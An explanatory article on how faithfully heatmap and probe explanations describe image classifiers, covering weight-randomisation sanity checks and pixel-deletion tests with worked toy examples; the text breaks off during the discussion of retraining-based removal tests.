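# How faithfully post-hoc explanations describe vision models, and how the design of probes changes the answer

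## Heatmaps, probes and what it means for them to be faithful

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Training sets the values of its millions of parameters, but nobody can tell from those values why a photograph received its label. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to recover that reason after training, without changing the model. Two kinds are common in vision research. A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, assigns an importance to each pixel or region of an image for one output of the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they predict some property, such as the presence of stripes.

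An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and neither heatmaps nor probes are guaranteed to be faithful. A heatmap that covers the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network relied on the lawn. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has an independent record of the computation in human terms to compare the explanation with.

### From pixels to a class score

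ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, takes in a colour photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These numbers pass through a series of layers that transform them, and the output of each layer is called its activations. The last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values in each cell, one for each channel. The network then averages each channel over the grid to produce a vector $a$ of 2,048 numbers. The part of the network that turns the image into activations is called the backbone.

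The head is what remains. In the usual case it is one linear layer with a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$, and it produces one raw score per class, the logit:

$$f_c = w_c \cdot a + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(f_c)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k)}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most heatmap methods explain a logit and leave out this step.

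A classifier's backbone and head are often trained separately. Self-supervised methods such as DINO train a backbone on images without labels, so none of its outputs stands for a class. CLIP trains one on pairs of images and captions. To turn such a backbone into a classifier, an engineer freezes its parameters and trains only a head on labelled images. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built their test models this way in *How to Probe*, then applied heatmap methods to the logits of the trained heads. Such a head is a probe, since it is a classifier trained on frozen activations. In their models, it held less than a tenth of the parameters. The engineer also chooses the head's depth and its training loss, which is usually cross-entropy and sometimes binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question.

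### How heatmap methods assign importance

Write $f(x)$ for the logit under explanation, $x_i$ for one input value and $\phi_i$ for the importance that a method gives it. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the logit changes when $x_i$ changes a little. **Input times gradient** multiplies the two:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a bias, the products of each input and its gradient add up exactly to the logit, but this is not generally guaranteed in deep networks. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so an input can matter a great deal and still have a gradient close to zero if the logit has already levelled off.

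**Integrated gradients** gets round this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often an all-black one, to the real image:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for input $i$, measured at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the real image. The importances now sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but they also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an importance of 1/2, while with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input gets 1 and the first gets 0. Both answers are correct, because each compares the point with a different baseline. This can be a problem for photographs, because a black pixel always scores zero against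 a black baseline, even when the network depends on that pixel being black.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts with the logit at the top of the network and distributes it downwards layer by layer. A neuron $j$ passes its share $R_j$ to the neurons beneath it in proportion to what each one contributed, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer. In practice people modify the rule, for example by adding a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. That version reduces to input times gradient when it is used throughout a bias-free network of ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), so the families overlap despite their different names.

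**Grad-CAM** works on the last convolutional grid and ignores the pixels. It averages the gradient of the logit over the grid for each channel $k$, uses that average $\alpha_k$ as the channel's weight, adds up the weighted channel maps $A^k$ and sets negative values to zero:

$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

In ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map has 49 cells. Software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which makes it look like soft blobs.

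**Perturbation methods** hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and takes the drop in the logit as the patch's importance. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, then uses the model's coefficients as the heatmap. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score its masked image received. These methods don't require access to the network's internals, but they require running it many times on images with holes or grey patches that look unlike anything in the training set.

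Vision transformers cut an image into patches and, in each layer, mix information between patches according to a matrix of attention weights $A^{(\ell)}$. **Attention rollout** replaces each matrix with $(A^{(\ell)} + I)/2$, where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information that bypasses the mixing step, and multiplies the results across layers. This product doesn't include a class score, so plain rollout gives the same map for every class. Other **attention-based methods** propagate the logit of a chosen class backwards through the attention layers, much as LRP does.

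**B-cos networks** take a different route, which is to change the model. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced the ordinary linear step $w \cdot a$ with

$$|\cos(a, w)|^{B-1} \; w \cdot a$$

Setting $B = 1$ gives the ordinary step back. With $B = 2$, a weight vector at 60 degrees to its input yields half the usual output, so a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, and training pushes weights and inputs into alignment. For any particular image the cosines are just numbers. Each layer then acts as a matrix, and the product of all the matrices is one matrix $W(x)$ that maps pixels to logits:

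$$f_c(x) = \sum_i W_{ci}(x)\, x_i$$

The heatmap consists of exactly the terms of this sum. Strictly speaking, such a heatmap is part of the model rather than a post-hoc addition. But $W$ depends on $x$, so deleting a pixel also changes the weights on all the others, and the logit may not fall by the amount the heatmap lists for that pixel.

With a linear head, the logit for a class is a weighted sum of backbone activations. Gairola and colleagues point out that, for many of these methods, including LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and the B-cos maps, the heatmap for the class is therefore the same weighted sum of the heatmaps for the individual activations. Two heads with different weights can thus produce different heatmaps from the same backbone.

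The methods often disagree about the same prediction from the same model. Krishna and colleagues, as reported by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, as with the two baselines above. Even so, a user is left with several explanations and no obvious reason to prefer one.

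### Probes, and the gap between readable and used

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a separate linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to each layer's activations $h$ without changing the network's parameters. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

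Part of that fall in error occurred because the later probes had more inputs. The probes used channel averages, and the number of channels rises from 256 in early layers to 2,048 in late ones. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across a run of layers that all had 1,024 channels, which the number of inputs cannot explain.

The decline looks paradoxical at first because a layer computes its output from the layer before it. By the data processing inequality, it cannot contain any information about the class that its predecessor lacked. But the form of the information changes with depth, and information can be present in activations without being readable by a given kind of probe. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture.

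How well a property can be read from a network's activations depends on the probe as well as on the network. In a small network for handwritten digits, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random, so a low error is poor evidence that a network has learned a property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language processing, describes a check by Hewitt and Liang that trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracts that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes. More flexible probes often scored well on both tasks, so their accuracy may come as much from memorising as from the network's activations.

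A probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the information. Suppose one of the 2,048 activations records stripes and every class has a weight of zero on it. A probe can detect stripes perfectly even though no logit depends on that activation. Something similar happens in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property from the activations.

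Even information that reaches the logits may have no effect on the decision. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a label $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the two logits are 0 and $Z - 2$. The second logit is either −2 or −1, so $Z$ can be recovered from it, but the first class always wins. The probability of the first class is 0.88 when $Z = 0$ and 0.73 when $Z = 1$. $Z$ therefore affects the model's confidence but not its choice of class, so a claim that a model "uses" something is incomplete unless the output is specified.

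Much work with probes concerns human concepts, such as "striped". A concept direction, or concept activation vector, is a vector $v$ in activation space meant to represent such a concept, so that the product $v \cdot a$ measures how strongly an image shows it. Researchers obtain $v$ from the weights of a linear probe or from a difference between average activations. If the activations feed straight into a linear head, adding $tv$ to $a$ changes the logit of class $c$ by exactly $t\,(w_c \cdot v)$. When $v$ is at right angles to $w_c$, moving along $v$ does not change that logit, however accurately $v$ separates striped images from plain ones.

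### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Most later discussion builds on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and the dangerous combination is high plausibility with low faithfulness. The paper gives the example of a judge who reads a convincing explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes it for the model's actual reason.

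They conclude from this that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject tests built on human-provided correct answers, which reward an explanation for matching what the model *should* have done. They also reject usefulness as a measure of faithfulness, and give the example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

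Accuracy is also distinct from faithfulness, since it measures how often the model's predictions are right. Engineers most need a faithful explanation when a prediction is wrong, because it shows what produced the mistake, even though it may look absurd.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic will always find an input where the two differ. They asked instead for measures of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and kinds of input. They also argued that claims that a model is interpretable by design, which would include those made for B-cos networks, need the same tests as any other claim.

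A more exact definition appeared in 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an explanation faithful, relative to a stated set of interventions on the model or its input, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The importance scores predict the effects of the interventions. If the scores imply a change of $\hat{\Delta}$ in the logit and the observed change is $\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$ for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.
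- **Validity.** The model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce, so that its response to them is more than guesswork.

The tolerance allows for degrees of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. However, the definition comes from work on language models at Guide Labs, whose own model learns by filling in masked words and has processed billions of them in training. Few image classifiers have trained on photographs with missing pixels, so a strict reading of validity would disqualify most removal tests, in which researchers delete the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and watch the output. Agreement applies easily to vision models, but validity is better treated there as a matter of degree.

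### A model small enough to check

Consider a classifier with two inputs. The first, $x_1$, measures how cow-shaped the object in the middle of a photograph is, and $x_2$ measures how much grass surrounds it. The logit for "cow" is

$$f(x) = 1\,x_1 + 4\,x_2$$

A photograph of a cow in a meadow has $x = (1, 1)$ and a logit of 5. Removing the cow lowers the logit by 1, and removing the grass lowers it by 4. Two heatmaps give different explanations of the prediction.

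| | Cow | Grass | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the logit when the feature goes to zero | 1 | 4 | |
| Heatmap A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Heatmap B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Heatmap A is exactly faithful because it predicts both removals with no error. Input times gradient, occlusion, LRP and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero all produce it, because in a linear model without a bias they compute the same products. Heatmap B is wrong by 3 on each removal. Most people would still choose it because it puts 80% of the importance on the cow, and it would also score higher on a test that rewarded importance inside the animal's outline. Checking completeness would not reveal the error, because both maps sum to 5.

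If the image instead shows a sheep in the meadow, then $x = (0, 1)$ and the cow logit is 4. If the sheep logit is 3, the classifier gets the animal wrong, and the faithful heatmap for "cow" highlights only grass. This heatmap accurately describes a bad model, even though it looks like a faulty explanation.

The validity condition matters even in this example. Suppose every training photograph showed both a cow and grass or neither, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal. A second model, $4x_1 + x_2$, would then give the same logit as the first on every training image, but heatmap B would be the faithful one for it. Only a photograph with a cow or grass but not both could distinguish the two models, and the training set would contain none.

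In real networks, unlike linear models, inputs can interact so that no heatmap both predicts the effect of removing each input and sums to the logit. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the logit is 1 and removing either input takes it to zero. A heatmap that correctly predicts single removals must therefore be (1, 1), but one that accounts for the logit without double counting must sum to 1. Integrated gradients assigns 1/2 to each input, which gives the correct sum but underestimates the effect of each removal by 1/2. Which requirement matters more depends on the intervention a user has in mind, and a faithfulness score reflects the test designer's choice between them.

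## Randomising a network's weights to see whether its heatmaps change

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, so heatmaps have to be tested indirectly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) does this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. If a heatmap describes the learned computation, it should then change. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that traces sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector doesn't use the classifier, so its output cannot explain the classifier, even when it outlines the object in the picture well.

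### The tests of 2018

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues first randomised the layer that outputs the logits and recomputed the heatmap for the same image. They then randomised the next block down as well, and continued in this way for 17 steps until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

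At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original using four measures. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels by importance and are 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated ones. One used signed importances and the other used absolute values, which treat evidence against a class like evidence for it. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in them. To calibrate the measures, they compared real heatmaps with random noise, and every average was within 0.005 of zero.

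The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the random layers accumulated. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but lets a ReLU unit pass the signal back only if both the unit's activation and the incoming signal are positive. This produces crisp, attractive outlines, which barely changed at any stage. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these outlines by the Grad-CAM map, also failed. In a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same with trained weights as with completely random ones.

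For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on the measure. Rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when it was computed on signed values, but stayed high on absolute values, and the outline of the bird remained visible. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the photograph's structure appears in the map whatever the gradient is. Grad-CAM's pass also depended on the measure. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

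In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which left accuracy on new images of digits at chance. They compared heatmaps from these networks with heatmaps from networks trained on the true labels. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

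A very small network may explain why edges remain in heatmaps after the weights are randomised. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine units around the pixel are active. The pattern of active units is constant within a uniform region but changes at an edge, so even a random filter produces a heatmap that traces edges.

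### The argument, and a mechanism behind the failures

The case against a failing method has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful heatmap depends on the learned weights, so it changes when random numbers replace them.
2. This method's heatmaps barely change when random numbers replace the weights.
3. Therefore this method's heatmaps are not faithful.

The argument is valid, but it depends on the randomisation changing what a correct heatmap would show and on the similarity measure detecting change. Most later criticism concerns one of these two conditions.

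In the meantime, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a mathematical reason for many of the failures, which they set out in *When Explanations Lie*. They studied modified backpropagation methods, which send a relevance score back through the network by custom rules in place of the gradient. Several of these methods use the $z^+$ rule, a variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{[z_{ij}]^+}{\sum_{i'} [z_{i'j}]^+} R_j$$

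Here $[z]^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each layer now multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries, and the heatmap is the product of all these matrices applied to the starting vector. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under conditions that fully connected layers meet, this product approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of layers grows. A rank-1 matrix turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Since software rescales heatmaps before displaying them, the multiple changes the displayed heatmap only if it is negative, which flips the signs.

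A toy case with two units per layer shows how fast this happens. Let every layer apply the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

and start with all the relevance on the first unit for one class, (1, 0), and all of it on the second for another, (0, 1). After one layer the relevances are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After five they are (0.430, 0.570) and (0.428, 0.572). The two classes started as far apart as possible and ended with nearly the same heatmap. A trained last layer and a random one would end up with nearly the same heatmap for the same reason.

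Sixt and colleagues observed this in full-sized networks. They compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class on 200 images. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. For one photograph, the $z^+$ rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

DeepLIFT was the only modified method that Sixt and colleagues tested that passed. It propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. They predicted that it would converge without this mixing, and it did when they removed it. The basic LRP rule also avoids convergence, because it keeps negative contributions, so whether LRP passes depends on which rule is used. One popular compromise applies the basic rule in the final dense layers and positive-weighted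 rules in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the resulting maps did respond to random weights, but mainly by brightening or dimming whole areas, while the fine detail stayed the same.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because discarding negative signals makes the backward pass non-linear. To explain this method's behaviour, Sixt and colleagues cite an analysis by Nie and colleagues, which indicates that it tends to reconstruct the input. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. The original claim that these maps ignore the weights altogether was therefore too strong, and the X-ray comparison is doubtful if it used the same code. The finding that the maps ignore the later layers still holds, and it is serious because those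 layers determine the class.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favourable reading, in which these maps represent the input information that went into the decision and are not scores for the inputs. It also criticises earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new, though this criticism does not fit Sixt and colleagues well, given the DeepLIFT prediction. Even on the more favourable reading, a map that is the same for the cat and the dog cannot show which information favoured one over the other.

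### When the correct heatmap would not change

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed the assumption that a correct heatmap must differ between a trained and a random network. They pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may well respond to that digit, in which case the correct map highlights it for both networks, and similar maps are not evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, could have the same problem.

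They therefore designed tasks in which the right maps had to differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, each from a different group of five classes, and used the class of the photograph from the first group as the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate on these pairs. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted both halves in a random network but only the espresso in the fine-tuned one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed on these tasks.

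Yona and Greenfeld present example maps but no similarity scores. Their evidence shows that the choice of task alone can make a method fail the test. But they compared whole networks, so it doesn't rule out that guided backpropagation ignores the later layers. A network trained from scratch differs from a random one in its early layers too, and a method that uses only those layers would still pass.

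### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the weight-randomisation test, but clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers hid the pixels each map ranked highest. In the preprint (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), they tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked patches one after another with blurred copies and recording how the prediction fell.

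They traced part of the conflict to the similarity measure. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two heatmaps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their average values by a factor that compares how the values vary within them. With a constant $c$, the second factor is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and only $c$ remains in the numerator, so the factor is tiny when the variances are large compared with $c$. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore score almost perfectly. In the 2018 calibration, noise had already scored about zero, which is also the score that counts as a pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the plain gradient may score well partly because it is noisy.

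The order of randomisation also contributes to the conflict. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, such as one in a smooth lake surface, then neither does $f$, and a faithful heatmap gives that pixel almost no importance before or after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for this effect. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the formula gives the smaller ones at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones under random weights.

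Networks such as ResNet keep even more, because skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their old values. A faithful heatmap should then stay partly the same rather than change completely.

This rules out ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. But their argument about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and it can't explain identical maps for a cat and a dog when the weights are unchanged. The good results of modified backpropagation on the hiding test are also compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. In a photograph of a single object, a map that highlights the object's contours will highlight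 pixels that matter, even if it would show the same contours for any class.

### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two replacements in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), deals with noise in the heatmaps by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the resulting heatmaps before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises layers from the bottom up, so that no learned lower layers remain to shape the maps.

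With smoothing, gradient methods looked worse and modified backpropagation methods hardly changed, as Binder and colleagues would predict. But the effect was small. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. The kind of noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap, and the mechanism that Sixt and colleagues identified could explain much of the rest.

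The second replacement, Efficient MPRT, drops similarity measures. It sorts the values of a heatmap into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and compares the map $e$ from the trained network with the map $\hat{e}$ from a fully random one:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive score means that the map became more complex after randomisation, which Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method. Pure noise is about equally complex before and after, so it scores near zero and no longer gets the best score. None of the ten methods tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

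The new score has its own limitation, because a histogram records the values in a heatmap but not their positions. If randomisation moved all the importance from the cat to the sofa without changing the values, $q$ would be zero. It is also not obvious that a correct heatmap of a random network must be more complex than one of a trained network.

### What a pass establishes

The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed for interpretability, randomising from the deepest layers down and comparing maps by absolute rank and Pearson correlation. The similarity was low, which the paper presents as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That inference goes too far. If a method is deterministic, a change in its maps proves that they depend on the weights, which is necessary for faithfulness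 but not sufficient.

An unfaithful method can pass this test. Suppose a method computes the correct importances for the classifier with the logit $1\,x_1 + 4\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is cow shape and $x_2$ is grass, but then swaps them. For the cow in the meadow, it produces the unfaithful heatmap B, with 4 for the cow and 1 for the grass. When random weights of −2 and 0.5 replace the learned ones, it gives the cow 0.5 and the grass −2. The method passes because its heatmap depends on every weight and changes as much as the correct one does. To detect the swap, a tester has to keep the learned weights and change the image.

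## Deleting the pixels a heatmap ranks highest

A removal test changes the photograph and leaves the network's weights as they are. If a heatmap correctly identifies the pixels behind a prediction, deleting those pixels should weaken the prediction faster than deleting others would. The test needs no human annotations and works on any classifier, which helps explain why researchers use it so often.

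### How the test works

1. Compute a heatmap for one photograph and one class.
2. Rank the pixels, or square patches of pixels, from most to least important.
3. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a fill, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the photograph.
4. Run the network on the damaged photograph and record the probability of the class.
5. Delete more pixels and run the network again, until the whole photograph is gone.
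6. Plot the probability against the share of pixels deleted and take the area under the curve.

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the photograph without its $k$ highest-ranked pixels, out of $N$. The area, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define it, is then an average of probabilities:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A low deletion score is good because it means the probability collapsed early. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, most important first, so a high insertion score is good.

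We can divide the earlier cow classifier's photograph of a cow in a meadow into four patches, which contribute 2.5 (near grass), 1.5 (far grass), 1 (cow) and 0 (sky) to the "cow" logit of 5. If the only other class is "sheep", with a logit fixed at 2, softmax gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 for the intact photograph. Deleting patches lowers this probability as follows.

| Order of deletion | After 1 patch | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Deletion score |
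|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near grass, far grass, cow, sky | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Cow, near grass, far grass, sky | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first order comes from a faithful heatmap. The second puts the cow first, as most people would. The faithful heatmap correctly gets the better score, but the unfaithful one still scores clearly better than a random order because it places the grass ahead of the sky.

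Researchers often also run the test in reverse, deleting the least important patches first. With a good ranking, the probability should stay high for as long as possible. The area is 0.64 for the faithful heatmap and 0.54 for the other. Subtracting the deletion score from this area gives combined scores of 0.36 and 0.17, while a random ranking scores zero on average.

Insertion adds almost nothing to this pair of tests if it uses the same fill. Restoring the top $k$ pixels to a blank image produces the same picture as deleting the other $N-k$ from the photograph, so the insertion curve is the least-important-first curve reversed. The areas under the two curves differ by at most $1/N$.

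All these scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels. Importances of 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0 score the same as importances of 100, 3, 2 and 1. A perfect score is therefore a weaker requirement than the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, under which the importances must also predict how much each removal changes the output.

### A damaged photograph is a new kind of input

The main objection to removal tests is that the network was never trained on photographs with holes in them. Its output may fall because it responds erratically to the holes, even if the missing pixels contained no evidence for the class. Ordinary classifiers therefore don't meet the validity condition described earlier.

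The choice of fill affects the scores. Schinagl and colleagues tested the same heatmaps on the same vision transformer with three fills. The deletion score of integrated gradients was 0.156 with black, 0.175 with grey and 0.227 with a blurred copy. Most methods kept roughly the same rank across fills, but a larger change in procedure reversed the order of two methods, TIS and MDA. TIS measures the model's output for many subsets of patches, while MDA searches each photograph for the patch order with the best deletion and insertion scores. Over 50,000 photographs and all three fills, TIS scored 0.496 on insertion minus deletion and MDA scored 0.456. Under MDA's own protocol, which used 5,000 photographs that the network classified confidently, a black fill for deletion and a blur for insertion, MDA scored 0.624 and TIS scored 0.565. Both the photographs and the fills differed between the two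 tests, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

A more realistic fill has its own problem, because it restores the deleted evidence when the rest of the photograph predicts it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to define a model's output when a feature is absent. One substitutes a reference value, such as black. The other averages the output over the values the feature would plausibly take, given everything still visible. The two agree in general only if the features are independent. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and that the network depends heavily on grass. The most plausible fill for the missing ground under a cow is then more grass, so the deletion changes nothing despite that dependence.

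### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the highest-ranked share of pixels from every photograph in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered photographs and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from photographs with missing pixels, the unfamiliarity of such images can no longer explain a fall in accuracy. The deletions must have removed information that the remaining pixels do not supply.

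Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which only some inputs carried information. When a ranking put the useless inputs first, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs had been deleted and only informative ones remained. They also compared real heatmaps with random rankings and concluded that many popular methods did no better than chance. Deleting most of a photograph at random also lowers accuracy, so a steep fall in accuracy supports a heatmap only if it is steeper than the fall from random deletion.

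ROAR takes a lot of computation because each heatmap method needs newly trained networks at each level of deletion. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three repeats, for a total of 120 training runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

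Another drawback, which matters more for faithfulness, is that ROAR tests a different model. The heatmaps come from the original network, but the accuracy comes from networks trained after the pixels are deleted. Suppose again that cows and grass always appear together in the cow classifier's training photographs. A faithful heatmap ranks the grass first, so ROAR deletes the grass and trains a new network, which learns to recognise cows by their shape and loses no accuracy. If a heatmap ranks the cow first instead, the new network learns to use the grass and again loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore gives both heatmaps the same poor score, although the first describes the original network much better.

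Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of information is gone. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT) were removed, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the image's pixels were gone. The remaining 30% were enough to train an accurate classifier, but the original network may still have relied on the pixels these methods ranked highest.

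Redundancy between neighbouring pixels may also give blurry heatmaps better scores. If a heatmap scatters its top pixels across a photograph, a new network can infer most of the missing values from their neighbours. This is harder if the top pixels form a solid blob, because the neighbours are missing too. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than a finer-grained method called InputIBA. Smoothing the InputIBA maps nearly eliminated the difference, although smoothing adds no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurriness in ROAR.

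### What the outline of the hole gives away

Retraining also allows a network to classify images by the shape of the deleted region. Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the pixels of a bird, and the test paints them grey. The photograph now contains a grey silhouette of a bird, and a network retrained on such photographs can learn to recognise the silhouettes. Its accuracy then stays high, which wrongly suggests that the deleted pixels did not matter.

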